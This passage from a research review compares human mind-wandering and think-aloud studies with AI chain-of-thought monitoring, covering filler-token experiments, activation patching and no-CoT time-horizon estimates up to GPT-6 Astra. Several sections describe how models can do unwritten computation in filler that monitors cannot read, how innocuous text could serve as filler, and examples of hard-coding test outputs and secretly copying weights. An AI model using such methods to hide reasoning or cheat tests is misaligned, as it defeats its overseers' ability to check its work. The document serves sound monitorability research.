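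Several of these cases resemble ones that Seli, Kane and colleagues (2018) use in *Mind-wandering as a natural kind* to argue that no single definition of mind-wandering is adequate. They compare mind-wandering to games. Chess, football and solitaire share no single feature that makes them games, but they overlap in many ways, and some are more typical games than others. Seli and colleagues recommend that researchers keep "mind-wandering" as an umbrella term and state exactly which kind of thought they measured.

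Christoff and colleagues replied that this approach fails to distinguish mind-wandering from other thought. Seli and colleagues published a second paper the same year, *The Family-Resemblances Framework for Mind-Wandering Remains Well Clad*, arguing that the rival definition has the same problem. If people rated from 1 to 10 how constrained their thoughts were, nobody could say at which number mind-wandering stops. They also argued that an exclusive definition would disqualify nearly all the earlier research, because 94.5% of researchers in 2016 defined mind-wandering as task-unrelated thought.

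Seli and colleagues seem right that no experiment could show which feature defines mind-wandering. But Christoff and colleagues have good reason to want studies to measure how thoughts move, since a study that measures only their topics will put a depressed person's repetitive worrying and an idle daydream in the same category. Researchers can satisfy both sides by asking about each feature separately. The trial protocol *Feasibility of Internet-Based Mind-Body Training for Adults With Subjective Cognitive Decline* includes separate questions about how far people's minds had wandered from what they were doing, how far they were directing their thoughts, how aware they were of their thoughts, and how freely those thoughts moved.

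Brain scans can't replace these questions. The default mode network is active at rest, but Christoff and colleagues point out that it is also active when people deliberately recall an event, plan their future or work out what someone else is thinking. So activity in the network doesn't show that someone's mind is wandering, let alone what they are thinking about. *Increasing cognitive-emotional flexibility with meditation and hypnosis* (Fox, Kang and colleagues, 2016) reports that other regions are also active during mind-wandering, including parts of the lateral prefrontal cortex. It also describes an experiment in which mind-wandering activated very similar regions whether or not people had noticed it, though many of those regions were less active when people had noticed.

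### Voicing thoughts and explaining them

A thought probe gives researchers one answer every few minutes. To get a continuous record, they ask people to think aloud as they work. The transcript is the closest human counterpart to a chain of thought. Many psychologists distrusted such records because of introspection's bad reputation. In the 1980s, Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that these psychologists were treating two very different requests as the same.

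Someone multiplying 17 by 6 might mutter "sixty, forty-two, a hundred and two". The person was having these thoughts anyway, and Ericsson and Simon held that voicing such thoughts may slow people down but doesn't change the order of their thoughts. If an experimenter asks for an explanation, the person has to produce something like "I split 17 into 10 and 7 because those are easier", which may not have crossed their mind before. Explaining can change people's thinking, because they have to attend to things they would otherwise have ignored.

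Fox, Ericsson and Best tested this in 2011 with a meta-analysis of 94 studies, which *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* summarises. People's performance did not change when they only voiced their thoughts, but it improved when they had to give further information, such as explanations. Some evidence suggests that the effect of voicing thoughts depends on the task, but the average across the studies is good support for the distinction.

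The unchanged average score is weaker support for trusting the transcripts, because people can reach the same score in different ways, and their thinking may still have changed. It also doesn't show how much the transcripts leave out. Ericsson and Simon accepted that people can voice only what they attend to. A person multiplying 17 by 6 can say "forty-two" but cannot describe how they recalled it. *What You Find Depends on How You Measure It*, a study of medical diagnosis, lists this among the limits of its own method, since a doctor's spoken reasoning may omit relevant steps taken automatically. In the terms used for AI traces, thinking aloud can be faithful and still have poor coverage.

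### The reasons people give

People are less reliable when they report causes. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected evidence that people often don't know why they judged or acted as they did. In their best-known experiment, shoppers inspected four pairs of stockings and said which was best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it directly, nearly all denied that it had affected their choice.

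Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people answer such questions by drawing on general ideas about what would make someone prefer one thing to another. Their answers are accurate when those ideas happen to fit the case. Most people would not think of an item's position on a table as a reason to prefer it, so the shoppers did not mention it.

An older experiment by Maier shows that the failure is not universal. *Thoughts Beyond Words* (Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks, 1993) describes how Maier gave people a hint to the solution of a puzzle and made it look like an accident. People who said they had worked out the solution step by step also reported the hint and its effect, while those who said it had come in a flash gave no sign of having been aware of the hint.

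Asking people to explain a judgement can change it. *Thoughts Beyond Words* also describes an experiment by Wilson and Schooler in which one group tasted and rated strawberry jams, while another wrote down reasons for their preferences before rating them. The first group's ratings agreed quite well with those of expert tasters, but the second group's showed little agreement. The second group's ratings did closely match their written reasons, so an observer who checked only that match would have found the explanations excellent, although writing them had apparently changed people's minds about the jam.

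None of this contradicts Ericsson and Simon, who defended reports of current thoughts but not later answers to "why" questions. A reasoning model's trace often contains both, such as the intermediate results of a calculation in one paragraph and reasons for choosing a supplier in the next. If models are at all like people in this respect, an overseer should trust the results more than the reasons. This hypothesis needs to be tested on models, because the human studies can't establish it.

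### Whether talking prevents insight

Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks made a stronger claim, that talking can stop some kinds of thinking from succeeding. They studied insight problems, which most people can solve but tend to get stuck on until the answer suddenly occurs to them. In one example, a boy's father has just died in a car crash, and the doctor at the hospital says, "This child is my son!" Solvers have to realise that the doctor is the boy's mother. The researchers suggested that solving such problems depends on a less obvious memory coming to mind, and that talking keeps people busy with the ideas they already have.

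"Thoughts Beyond Words" (Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks, 1993) reports four experiments. In the first, researchers interrupted people partway through a problem and asked some to describe their strategies, while others did something unrelated. Those who described their strategies solved fewer problems. The second experiment repeated this result and ruled out the possibility that the interruption had helped the other group. In the third, people thought aloud as they worked, which made them worse at insight problems but had no effect on ordinary ones. In the fourth, thinking aloud did the same harm even when the researchers encouraged people to consider other approaches. The third and fourth results are the hardest to reconcile with Ericsson and Simon's view, because nobody had asked the participants to explain their thinking.

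*Dissociable Effects of Verbalization on Solving Insight and Non-Insight Problems* (2025) reviews later studies, which disagree. Fleck and Weisberg allowed ten minutes per problem and found that thinking aloud made no difference to the solution rate of any of their insight problems. In *Verbalization and problem solving*, Gilhooly, Fioratou and Henretty (2010) compared 40 people who worked silently with 40 who thought aloud. Thinking aloud did more harm on spatial problems than on verbal ones, but its effect did not differ significantly between insight and non-insight problems.

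Macchi and Bagassi found in 2012 that thinking aloud harmed performance on two insight problems. The 2025 review also counts an experiment by Ball and colleagues as evidence of harm, but the people who thought aloud eventually solved about as many problems as those who worked silently. They lagged for somewhat more than the first half of the available time, so thinking aloud seems to have slowed insight more than blocked it.

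*Dissociable Effects of Verbalization* adds an experiment with 120 students, in four groups of 30. Half tried an insight problem in which five lines form a deer looking right and the solver has to move one line to make it look another way. The others tried an arithmetic puzzle in which letters stand for numbers. Talking significantly reduced success on the deer problem and greatly improved it on the arithmetic puzzle.

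This contrast is striking, but it rests on one problem of each kind. Only the deer problem is spatial, so the result could reflect the difference Gilhooly and colleagues found and have little to do with insight. The students also had to explain their procedure, and the researchers reminded them to talk after 15 seconds of silence. This goes beyond voicing thoughts and could explain some of the benefit on the arithmetic puzzle. So the claim that talking impairs insight has some support but no dependable replication. A much better test would use more problems, including spatial and verbal ones of each kind, and wouldn't ask for explanations.

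### Putting the same questions to machines

Four questions from this research apply to any system that might be doing something other than its task:

1. Does off-task processing occur?
2. What is it about?
3. Can the system report it?
4. Does it change behaviour?

People can often report that their mind was wandering when prompted but rarely notice it otherwise, as with the reader who pressed the key only 8 times. For an overseer of an AI system, the worry is processing that changes what the system does but never appears in its reports. Off-task processing that doesn't affect behaviour matters much less, and a monitor can read whatever a model writes down.

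For machines, the task-based definition is the easiest of the three to use, because the prompt usually specifies the task. It is much less clear what it would mean for a model to drift unintentionally. Investigators might measure free movement by tracking how quickly the content of the activations changes from one token to the next. By this measure, a model that kept returning to one unrelated theme would look more like a person ruminating than a person daydreaming.

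Psychologists depend heavily on what people tell them to establish that off-task processing occurs. Anyone who runs a language model on their own hardware can record all of its activations directly at every token. This is a large advantage over brain scanning, in which each measurement combines the activity of a great many cells. But the recording is just numbers, and the investigator needs some method of decoding them to find out what they represent. A decoder designed to look for chess may detect it where there is none. Investigators can check for this with a comparison condition, as psychologists do, by applying the decoder to the same task with no chess in the prompt and seeing how often it still detects chess.

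It is hard to know whether a model's account of what it was thinking about is accurate. The question is a new prompt, so answering it becomes the model's task. A self-caught count has a similar problem, since the model will report its lapses only if it is instructed or trained to, and watching for them may then become part of the task. Models also learn from many human descriptions of mind wandering, so a model could give a convincing account of a daydream without any corresponding processing, much as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers gave plausible reasons unrelated to the real cause. To count as evidence, the report should change when an investigator changes the activations it is supposed to describe.

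Experiments on models can also settle causal questions that studies of readers leave open. If researchers suspect that off-task activity worsened a translation, they can suppress that activity, run the same prompt again and compare the two translations. They can't repeat a person's reading of a page with one daydream removed. Researchers can also copy a model's conversation at any point and question the copy while the original continues undisturbed, whereas a thought probe always interrupts the person.

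Some assumptions in the human research may not hold for models. When a person's mind wanders, they experience something, and a probe is a question about that experience. Nobody has shown that language models have a comparable experience, so off-task processing in a model is not evidence that it daydreams as people do. A break may help people simply because they recover from fatigue, but an ordinary model's weights don't change between requests, so it has no fatigue to recover from. It may do worse late in a long conversation, but the amount of text it has to handle could explain that.

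The comparison with thinking aloud is also misleading because a person who stops talking can continue a sum in their head, step by step, for as long as they can remember the intermediate results. A model that has to answer without writing loses the additional consecutive steps that writing allows, as well as the record of them. To find out how much the model can still do, researchers have to test it without the written steps.

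## Better answers after meaningless filler text

The simplest way to test a model without written steps is to make it answer immediately. In a variation on this test, researchers put meaningless filler text, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 300, between the question and the answer. Models from 2023 did no better with filler than without it, but several recent models answer noticeably more questions correctly with it.

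This effect looks a lot like incubation in human problem solving, because performance improves after an interval with no visible work. In an AI model, however, researchers can inspect and alter what happens during that interval.

### More width, no more depth

Writing dots did not get the three-layer toy model past the third line of its sum, and no other filler would have either. Filler adds positions, and the network computes a full set of activations at every token, including the meaningless ones, which it can use when processing later tokens. If the researcher supplies the filler, the network can process all these positions at the same time.

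Extra positions help when a problem splits into parts that don't depend on each other. Multiplying two four-digit numbers by hand takes sixteen products of single digits, and none of them depends on another. A network that can't compute all sixteen at one position could in principle spread them over several filler dots and combine the results afterwards.

According to the theoretical analysis in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025), adding filler controls the width of a model's computation, while running the layers repeatedly controls its depth. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) notes that filler is strictly less powerful than a chain of thought.

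Extra width can sometimes substitute for depth. The forum post *Filler tokens don't allow sequential reasoning* argues that filler doesn't let a model do long secret reasoning, but a reply points out that filler can still help with problems that look sequential. Suppose a calculation has five consecutive steps. Each step takes 20 layers at a single position but only 12 when the network spreads the work over several positions. A model with 80 layers can then finish four steps without filler and all five with it.

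Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, designed a task to suit this kind of computation. They gave a four-layer network a list of three-digit numbers and asked whether any three of them sum to a multiple of ten in every column. For example, 136, 482 and 592 qualify because their columns sum to 10, 20 and 10. A list of twelve numbers contains 220 triples. With enough dots, the network can use each dot to add one pair and search for a third number that completes it. At the answer position, it then only has to check whether any of these searches succeeded. Networks trained with dots got every case right. Networks trained without them reached 66%, which was close to guessing, even though they trained for five times as long.

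The networks learned this only from examples that spelled out the sums of the pairs. Training on dots alone left them at about 71% on a longer version of the task, no better than without dots. Training on worked solutions in which each step depended on the previous one, as in most human reasoning, didn't help either. Pfau and colleagues therefore thought the models of the time were unlikely to benefit, though they warned that larger ones might. Sachan (2023) had already found no benefit for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or Claude 2 in *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*.

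### A gain without special training

By the end of 2025 this had changed. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats to improve…*, Greenblatt (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a set of 907 mostly easy competition problems and made it answer immediately. It got 45.2% right, which rose to 51.0% when the prompt counted to 300 after each problem. On generated arithmetic problems, counting to 100 raised its score from 46.8% to 58.7%. Repeating the problem several times worked about as well. The much older Claude 3 Opus also did better with repeats, so the ability had existed for some time before anyone reported it.

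A commenter suggested a duller explanation. Greenblatt's prompt told the model that the filler would give it extra space to process the problem, so perhaps the model took this as a hint that the answer ought to be correct. Greenblatt then varied the prompt:

- With filler and the original explanation, Opus 4.5 scored 51.1%.
- With filler and no explanation, it scored 50.4%.
- With filler described as a distraction, it scored 51.1%.
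- With the explanation but no filler, it scored 45.8%, about the same as with neither.

So the filler itself produced the gain, and the promise of extra space had no effect. The content hardly mattered for this model, which scored 50% with dots and 51% with "lorem ipsum", a dummy Latin text.

Filler can also make answers worse. Google's Gemini 3 Pro gained seven points on the competition problems after counting to 300, but on arithmetic it fell from 53.2% to 31.8% after counting to 100.

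### Seventeen kinds of filler

In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 models on three tasks: multiplying four-digit numbers, working out nested arithmetic expressions, and counting the variables in a short piece of code. They used 17 kinds of filler, including the digits of pi, Fibonacci numbers, names of animals and US states, random characters, and the word "pause" repeated. Each filler was the same for every problem, so it couldn't carry information about any particular problem.

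In the main comparison, the prompt contained ten solved examples with the same filler in each. The researchers also wrote the start of the model's reply, up to the word "Answer:", so that the model could not reason in words before answering. They report gains of up to 13 percentage points. The table gives accuracy without filler and after counting from 1 to 100, for the ten models whose replies they could start this way. It leaves out variable counting, which most of the models do almost perfectly anyway.

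| Model | Arithmetic | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% → 57.0% | 71.8% → 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% → 61.7% | 96.0% → 97.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5% → 40.2% | 61.0% → 65.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% → 32.7% | 70.6% → 77.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6% → 14.1% | 77.0% → 82.7% |
| GLM-4.7 | 12.4% → 12.6% | 31.5% → 35.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.4% → 22.8% | 92.0% → 95.1% |
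| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.9% → 16.0% | 99.3% → 99.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% → 9.7% | 69.6% → 69.2% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% → 13.4% | 42.2% → 39.2% |

The other three models were GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, whose providers don't let users write the start of a reply. Opus 4.6 seems to have gained 30 points on arithmetic, but this figure is unreliable because the model wrote out actual reasoning in about 90% of its outputs when asked to produce filler. The researchers discarded those outputs, and the problems that remained were probably the easier ones. Opus 4.5 gives an idea of the size of this distortion. Its accuracy with filler was 67.4% when the researchers discarded about 60% of its outputs, and 57.0% once they had stopped it from reasoning in words.

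The kind of filler made a large difference for Qwen3-235B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Random numbers and the digits of pi lowered its accuracy on multiplication when the prompt contained no solved examples. With ten examples, the same fillers raised accuracy, while some that had helped without examples lowered it. At one filler length, 13 of the 17 kinds of filler lowered accuracy without examples, but all 17 raised it with ten. The effect also depended on the task, as every filler helped the model count variables but none helped it with arithmetic.

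Adding examples to the prompt can reverse the effect of filler, which would be hard to explain if filler only added room for computation. Baherwani and colleagues conclude that the effect depends jointly on the filler and the text before it. Sometimes the cause is simple. Filler made of animal names reduced Qwen3.5-397B's multiplication accuracy from 90.6% to zero because the model stopped giving short answers and produced very long outputs instead.

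### What happens inside the filler

Baherwani and colleagues compared a filler that greatly helped Qwen3-235B count variables (names of animals) with one that helped only slightly (Fibonacci numbers). They used activation patching, which means copying activations from one run of a model into another and checking whether the output changes. Copying the activations of the animal names into a run with Fibonacci numbers recovered more than 90% of the difference in accuracy at any of the layers they tested up to layer 30 of 94. It recovered about half at layer 50 and none from layer 70 onwards. Copying the activations at only one position recovered none of the difference at any depth.

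Recovery at the first layer is expected, since replacing the activations there is almost the same as replacing the words. But patching still works at layer 30 and no longer works by layer 70, which suggests that between those layers the rest of the network gets most of what it uses from the filler. This result doesn't show what the network uses, and the researchers point out that early activations might steer a later computation without containing any part of it.

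They also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the correct answer from the network's activations. At layer 75, the probe was right 70.0% of the time with the animal names, 54.7% with the Fibonacci numbers and 56.0% with no filler, compared with 20% for guessing. The activations therefore held more detectable information about the answer with the more helpful filler, though a probe can detect information that the model never uses.

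Training did not strengthen the effect. When the researchers trained Qwen3-235B to imitate filler written by Opus 4.5, it learned to produce the filler but gained nothing from it. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers made it use certain fillers much more often and improved its multiplication in general. Afterwards it scored 73.6% with random numbers as filler and 73.2% without filler, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiments covered only one model and a few training methods, so they don't show whether developers could train a model to benefit from filler.

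Baherwani and colleagues also found that filler can help a model meet a second aim, given in its instructions, alongside its main task.

### Filler that cannot read the question

One of their controls suggests that filler tokens can improve accuracy without processing the question. Normally, each filler token can draw on all the earlier text through attention, including the question. The researchers blocked this for Qwen3-235B on multiplication with no solved examples. The model scored 57.3% without filler and 60.9% with counting as filler. When the filler could not attend to anything before it, the model still scored 60.7%. The gain also persisted in a separate set of runs with a lower baseline.

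With attention blocked, the filler positions had no access to the two numbers, so hidden work on the multiplication there can't have caused this gain. Whatever the filler contributed was the same for every problem. The researchers suggest that it may change how the model distributes its attention, or that the greater distance between question and answer may matter. A higher score alone therefore doesn't prove that a model used the filler to work on the question.

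That result covers only one model, one task and one kind of filler, and the gain was small, so it doesn't show that all filler gains arise this way. Outsiders can't block attention inside Opus 4.5, but they can approximate this by putting the filler before the question, where the filler tokens can't attend to it. Baherwani and colleagues tried this with the word "pause". On multiplication, Opus 4.5 gained 8.9 points with the filler after the question and 1.6 with it before. On arithmetic, it gained 6.7 points with the filler after the question and lost 1.6 with it before. This suggests that most of the model's gain requires filler that can attend to the question, although moving the filler also brings the question closer to the answer, which could account for some of the difference.

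Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) provide much more direct evidence in *Reading Between the Dots*, a study of the open models DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. They paired questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" with others that added the same number to a different fact. They then copied the stored keys and values at the filler positions from the first question's run into the second's, leaving the second question unchanged. With 100 dots, this raised the first question's answer from 96th to 11th place in DeepSeek V3's ranking of possible answers to the second. The model gave that answer outright in 13% of cases.

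This could not have happened if the dots contributed the same thing to every question. The effect is also concentrated in a minority of the filler positions. On questions that require adding two facts, Brauer and colleagues found the 12 positions where they could most often decode the first fact. Replacing only those positions produced 93% of the effect of replacing the whole filler, while replacing the other 41 produced very little.

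Researchers could often read intermediate values from a model's activations during the filler text. They translated the activations at each filler position into the words the model's final layer would have produced from them, removed whatever was common to all questions, and gave the 50 strongest candidates to a second language model. Without seeing the question, the second model identified the intermediate values in 82% to 94% of the cases the first model had answered correctly. For the sum of two atomic numbers, the first number appeared early in the filler dots, the second later, and the total just before the answer. When DeepSeek V3 got the sum wrong, both numbers usually appeared without the total, so it had recalled the numbers but failed to add them.

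DeepSeek V3's accuracy on systems of equations rose from 31% to 61% with filler text. The intermediate values appeared in the same order across the model's layers as in an immediate answer, but were spread over more token positions. This is the expected pattern if filler allows more computation in parallel without adding sequential steps.

On the tasks Brauer and colleagues chose, the computation was missing from the text but fairly easy to find in the activations, because every intermediate value was a number or a name. They caution that their method may miss computation that doesn't correspond to words, and note that they didn't test a model trained to hide its work.

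### The test on GPT-6 Astra

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (September 2026) mainly studies how hard a problem OpenAI's Astra can solve without writing out its reasoning, but it also includes a quick test of filler, which was again a row of numbers. The instructions were to give the final answer as the first token of the reply, and Astra used no hidden reasoning tokens in any of 71,000 samples.

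Astra answered 77.1% of competition mathematics problems correctly without filler. Its accuracy was 2.1 points higher when it first counted to 10, 6.5 points higher when it counted to 50 and 12.4 points higher when it counted to 500, then levelled off with longer counts. Chance is very unlikely to explain this steady rise with length.

Scores on most other tests changed little. Counting to 500 added 3.7 points both on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and on a test called Hash. Three more tests left little room to improve because Astra already scored 99% or higher on them. On a test of strategic scheming with numerical answers, Astra's score of 92.5% fell by 14.2 points after counting to 10 and by 10.4 after counting to 100. It fell by 3.8 points after counting to 500, which could be due to chance. That test has only 106 questions, and nobody has explained the result.

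The mathematics result does not show that Astra reasons better in general when it has filler. Greenblatt noted that his own results were consistent with filler helping only with arithmetic, which is a large part of many competition problems. Outsiders also can't inspect Astra's activations, so they can't tell from the test whether Astra used the filler positions to work on the problems, as DeepSeek V3 did, or whether filler helped in the way it helped Qwen3-235B when the filler positions had no access to the question.

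### Filler compared with a break

Some rival explanations for incubation are easy to rule out here. The filler comes before the model has given any answer, like a break that starts as soon as people have read the problem, so there is no failed attempt to forget. The filler is also the same for every question, so it can't contain a useful cue for a particular one. Greenblatt controlled for expectation by falsely promising filler, much as psychologists do by not telling people that they will return to a problem.

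Incubation experiments give everyone the same total working time, whereas filler experiments deliberately give one condition more computation. Blocking attention to the filler or placing it before the question is a useful control because the model gets the same amount of filler but can't use it to work on the question. This is the nearest equivalent to an equal-time group. Researchers can also swap the contents of the filler interval in one problem with those in another, as Brauer and colleagues did. Psychologists could test directly for unconscious work if they could do the same with people on a break.

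For at least some models and tasks, then, computation at the filler positions affects the answer but leaves nothing readable in the text. An overseer could easily spot and forbid a row of dots, but "lorem ipsum" works as well as dots for Opus 4.5, and Pfau and colleagues point out that harmless-looking text, such as a restatement of the question, could serve the same purpose. A model can also write the filler itself. Kimi K2.5 did so in 71% of attempts after seeing examples and an instruction not to reason in words. Brauer and colleagues report that in those attempts, counting raised its accuracy on systems of equations from 28.7% to 45.8%. Baherwani and colleagues left open whether the ordinary sentences of a chain of thought also work as filler.

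None of this is evidence of undirected thought. Brauer and colleagues decoded work on the question the model had just received, so the computation was directed but unwritten, like the rhyme Claude chose before starting its line. When their method missed the value they were looking for, it typically found another number from the same calculation or a number that was off by one. They didn't find the model thinking about something else during the dots, but they weren't looking for that. Their method removed whatever was common to all questions, so it would also have removed any unrelated content that appeared every time.

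## How hard a problem models can solve without writing

Filler text can increase the work a model does without writing it down, but an overseer first needs to know how much of this work a model can do. A model limited to the equivalent of a few seconds of human thought has to write out any elaborate plan in its chain of thought, where a monitor can read it, while a model that can do the equivalent of an hour might leave much of its planning out.

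### Why hard tasks should leave a trace

Korbak and colleagues rest their case for reading traces mainly on what they call the necessity of thinking out loud. Their argument has four steps:

1. The most severe harms, such as a sophisticated cyberattack or a model secretly copying its own weights to an outside computer, require advanced planning.
2. Such planning requires working memory, somewhere to keep one result while working out the next.
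3. In a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, a long enough chain of dependent steps has to use written text as that memory.
4. Models learn the ordinary meanings of words from human text, so by default people can understand what they write.

The third step is the most secure, because it follows from the fixed number of layers. The first is more doubtful, as Korbak and colleagues acknowledge. They think harms such as sabotage, which involve planning ahead and avoiding detection, probably need difficult reasoning. But an agent trusted with high-stakes work could do serious damage with very little thought, for example by deleting a company's customer records with one command.

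Even if all four steps hold, they guarantee only that some of the reasoning appears in the trace. A model could write out the harmless parts of a plan and keep the incriminating parts in its activations. The argument also applies only to "sufficiently difficult" tasks, and it includes no threshold for difficulty.

A weaker argument covers easier tasks. Models tend to write out their reasoning even when they could manage without it, which Korbak and colleagues call the propensity to think out loud. For example, a model asked to fix a faulty program might notice that it can pass the tests by making the program print the expected answers. This shortcut takes almost no planning, so the model doesn't need to write about it. If the trace contains "I'll just hard-code the outputs", a monitor can catch the cheating, but only because the model tends to write down reasoning it could have left out.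 The next model might not do this, for instance because its developer penalised long traces in training and it learned to skip steps.

Korbak and colleagues conclude that when a task doesn't require written reasoning, an innocent-looking trace is not strong evidence of safety. They also admit that nobody knows how much of monitoring's success so far came from models needing to write out their reasoning, and how much from their tendency to do so even when they don't need to. To find out how hard a task must be before models need to write, researchers have to measure what models can do without writing.

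### Measuring the limit in human minutes

Greenblatt (2025), in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could solve half of the mathematics problems that take a person about 3.5 minutes without writing any steps, and that the length of problem that models could solve this way had been doubling every nine months. Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, extended the method to 43 benchmarks in mathematics, coding, general knowledge, tool use and safety-related reasoning. They summarise a June 2026 paper known as "Think Fast", which covers 14 models from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026).

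The no-CoT time horizon is the human solving time at which a model that writes no reasoning succeeds half the time. Researchers calculate it as follows:

1. They estimate how long a person with a calculator, pencil and paper needs for each question. Ward and colleagues had human timings for some benchmarks and ran small trials for others. For the rest, they asked Claude Opus 4.7 to estimate the times, after giving it examples of real ones.
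2. They make the model answer with no reasoning first and record how often it is right.
3. They correct for guessing. On a test with four options, for example, a raw score of 70% counts as 60%, because a model that knew nothing would score 25%.
4. They plot success against the logarithm of human time and fit an S-shaped (logistic) curve.
5. They read off the time at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has a simple form. If t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon and s is the steepness, then the model's chance of success is

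p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^s)

When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. A small s means success declines slowly as problems get longer, so the model fails some very short problems and solves some very long ones.

To estimate the uncertainty, Ward and colleagues repeated the calculation 10,000 times with randomly resampled benchmarks, questions and answers, and allowed for errors in the human times. They also measured difficulty by the fewest reasoning tokens that OpenAI's older model o3-mini needed to solve each question in eight attempts.

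GPT-5.5's time horizon was about 3 minutes, or about 1,500 of o3-mini's tokens. Across the 14 models, the horizon doubled every 373 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 167 to 691 days. METR found a doubling time of 182 days on agentic software tasks where models may write as much as they like. The two trends diverged after GPT-4, and Ward and colleagues attribute this to reasoning models, which improved mostly by writing more and much less by doing more in each pass. They extrapolated the no-CoT trend to a horizon of about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030.

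The yearly doubling held in several checks, such as using only questions with measured human times or leaving out any one model. The absolute level is much less certain than the trend. For GPT-5.5, the 95% interval runs from 50 seconds to 62 minutes.

These figures describe what models could do without writing. Ward and colleagues don't claim that current models hide their reasoning, and they note that some write it out even when they don't need to. They also call their estimate a lower bound, because a reasoning model may not be used to answering immediately and a better prompt might improve its performance. The tests involve only directed computation, since the model always has a question to answer. A model that can do more per pass has more room for computation unrelated to its task, but a time horizon doesn't measure whether such computation occurs.

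### Astra and the ten imaginary tests

Three months after "Think Fast" appeared, its benchmarks were nearly too easy to measure the ability of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes a run of Astra on 37 of the benchmarks, 31 of them with short answers. Astra scored 98% or more on ten, while GPT-5.5 did so on four.

These near-perfect scores make it hard to fit a curve. To find the problem length at which success falls to 50%, researchers need problems both shorter and longer than that, and the suite had too few long ones. On the short-answer tests, the best-fitting curve put Astra's horizon at 150 minutes, with a steepness of only 0.276. Resampling gave a median of 7.2 hours and no finite upper limit.

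With h at 150 minutes and s at 0.276, this curve predicts that Astra would solve about a third of the problems that take a person 32 hours, immediately and without writing anything. That is hardly credible, because Astra can't solve most sudoku puzzles this way.

The researchers therefore added ten hypothetical benchmarks with problems of 2 to 96 human hours, and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them. The method gives each benchmark equal weight, so about a quarter of the evidence behind the new curve was an assumption. The best-fitting horizon fell from 150 minutes to 19. The result depends heavily on how many such benchmarks they add and how long the problems are:

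| Hypothetical benchmarks, all scored at zero | Median horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2 hours | 13 minutes to no upper limit |
| One, at 32 hours | 1.6 hours | 11 minutes to 219 hours |
| Three, at 4, 8 and 16 hours | 43 minutes | 10 minutes to 5.1 hours |
| Ten, from 2 to 96 hours (main estimate) | 23 minutes | 8 minutes to 1 hour |
| Twenty, from 1 hour upwards | 13 minutes | 6 to 28 minutes |

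A reader objected that the researchers should either have trusted their curve's prediction for long problems or said what other evidence they had. One of the researchers replied that no such curve is informative when a model gets nearly everything right, and that Astra does badly even on some short puzzles. The reply seems right about 32-hour problems, where a score near zero is a safe guess. It is less convincing about two-hour problems, and it can't justify the number ten, which the researchers chose to balance the ten benchmarks that Astra had mastered.

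They settled on a range of 8 minutes to 1 hour, "probably around 15-40 mins", a judgement informed by several rough calculations. Excluding the mastered benchmarks gives 9 minutes, which is probably too low because it discards Astra's best results.

Averaged over these tests, Astra is fairly reliable only on problems that take a person a minute or so, whether or not the imaginary tests are included. The human time at which it succeeds 80% of the time is 1 minute without them and 1.5 minutes with them. Even with the ten zeros, its success rate falls only gradually as problems get longer, so "a 20-minute horizon" doesn't mean that Astra can do whatever a person can do in 20 minutes.

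The direct comparison with GPT-5.5 is even stronger evidence of a jump. Astra scored at least as high as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks, and 19.5 percentage points higher on average. The intervals for the two models' horizons overlap, so the horizons alone are weak evidence. Some of the gain may come from a new prompt, which the researchers had not used with earlier models, that told Astra to answer in "immediate-recall mode". The prompt is unlikely to explain the rise from 28% to 92% on ARC-AGI-1, a test of finding the rule behind patterns of coloured squares.

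### Forty minutes of mathematics

The comparison is narrower in mathematics, where the problems are alike and people's solving times are easier to estimate. Astra's horizon on the competition problems from the filler test was about 24 minutes, with an interval of 17 to 41. Astra still fails enough of these problems that a curve can be fitted without hypothetical benchmarks.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) made its own estimate in its December 2026 report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. The report concludes that many of the properties that make agents easy to oversee are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article about the report, Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. No earlier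 model that the institute tested got beyond about 6 minutes.

A strong student works faster than most people, so a 40-minute problem on this scale is harder than one that takes an average person 40 minutes. However, the blog post *astra is hard to monitor* reports, citing OpenAI's documentation of the model, that the institute saw some chance that contamination had inflated its earlier estimate of about 30 minutes, made before Astra's release. Contamination here means that the problems or their solutions may have been in Astra's training data, so the model could have recalled answers without working them out.

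Contamination would have to affect several sets of problems to explain the whole pattern. Astra also improved greatly on tests where each question can be new, such as following a chain of look-ups, so memorised mathematics can't be the full explanation. Still, the 40-minute estimate is for one subject, in which AI has lately been exceptionally strong.

"Think Fast" used data up to April 2026 and forecast 7 minutes by 2028. In September 2026, even the bottom of the range for Astra was 8 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 19 takes 2.7 doublings, or about 2.7 years at the old rate. One model isn't enough to establish a new rate, but the old rate now looks like a poor basis for forecasts.

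### Why the limit is rising

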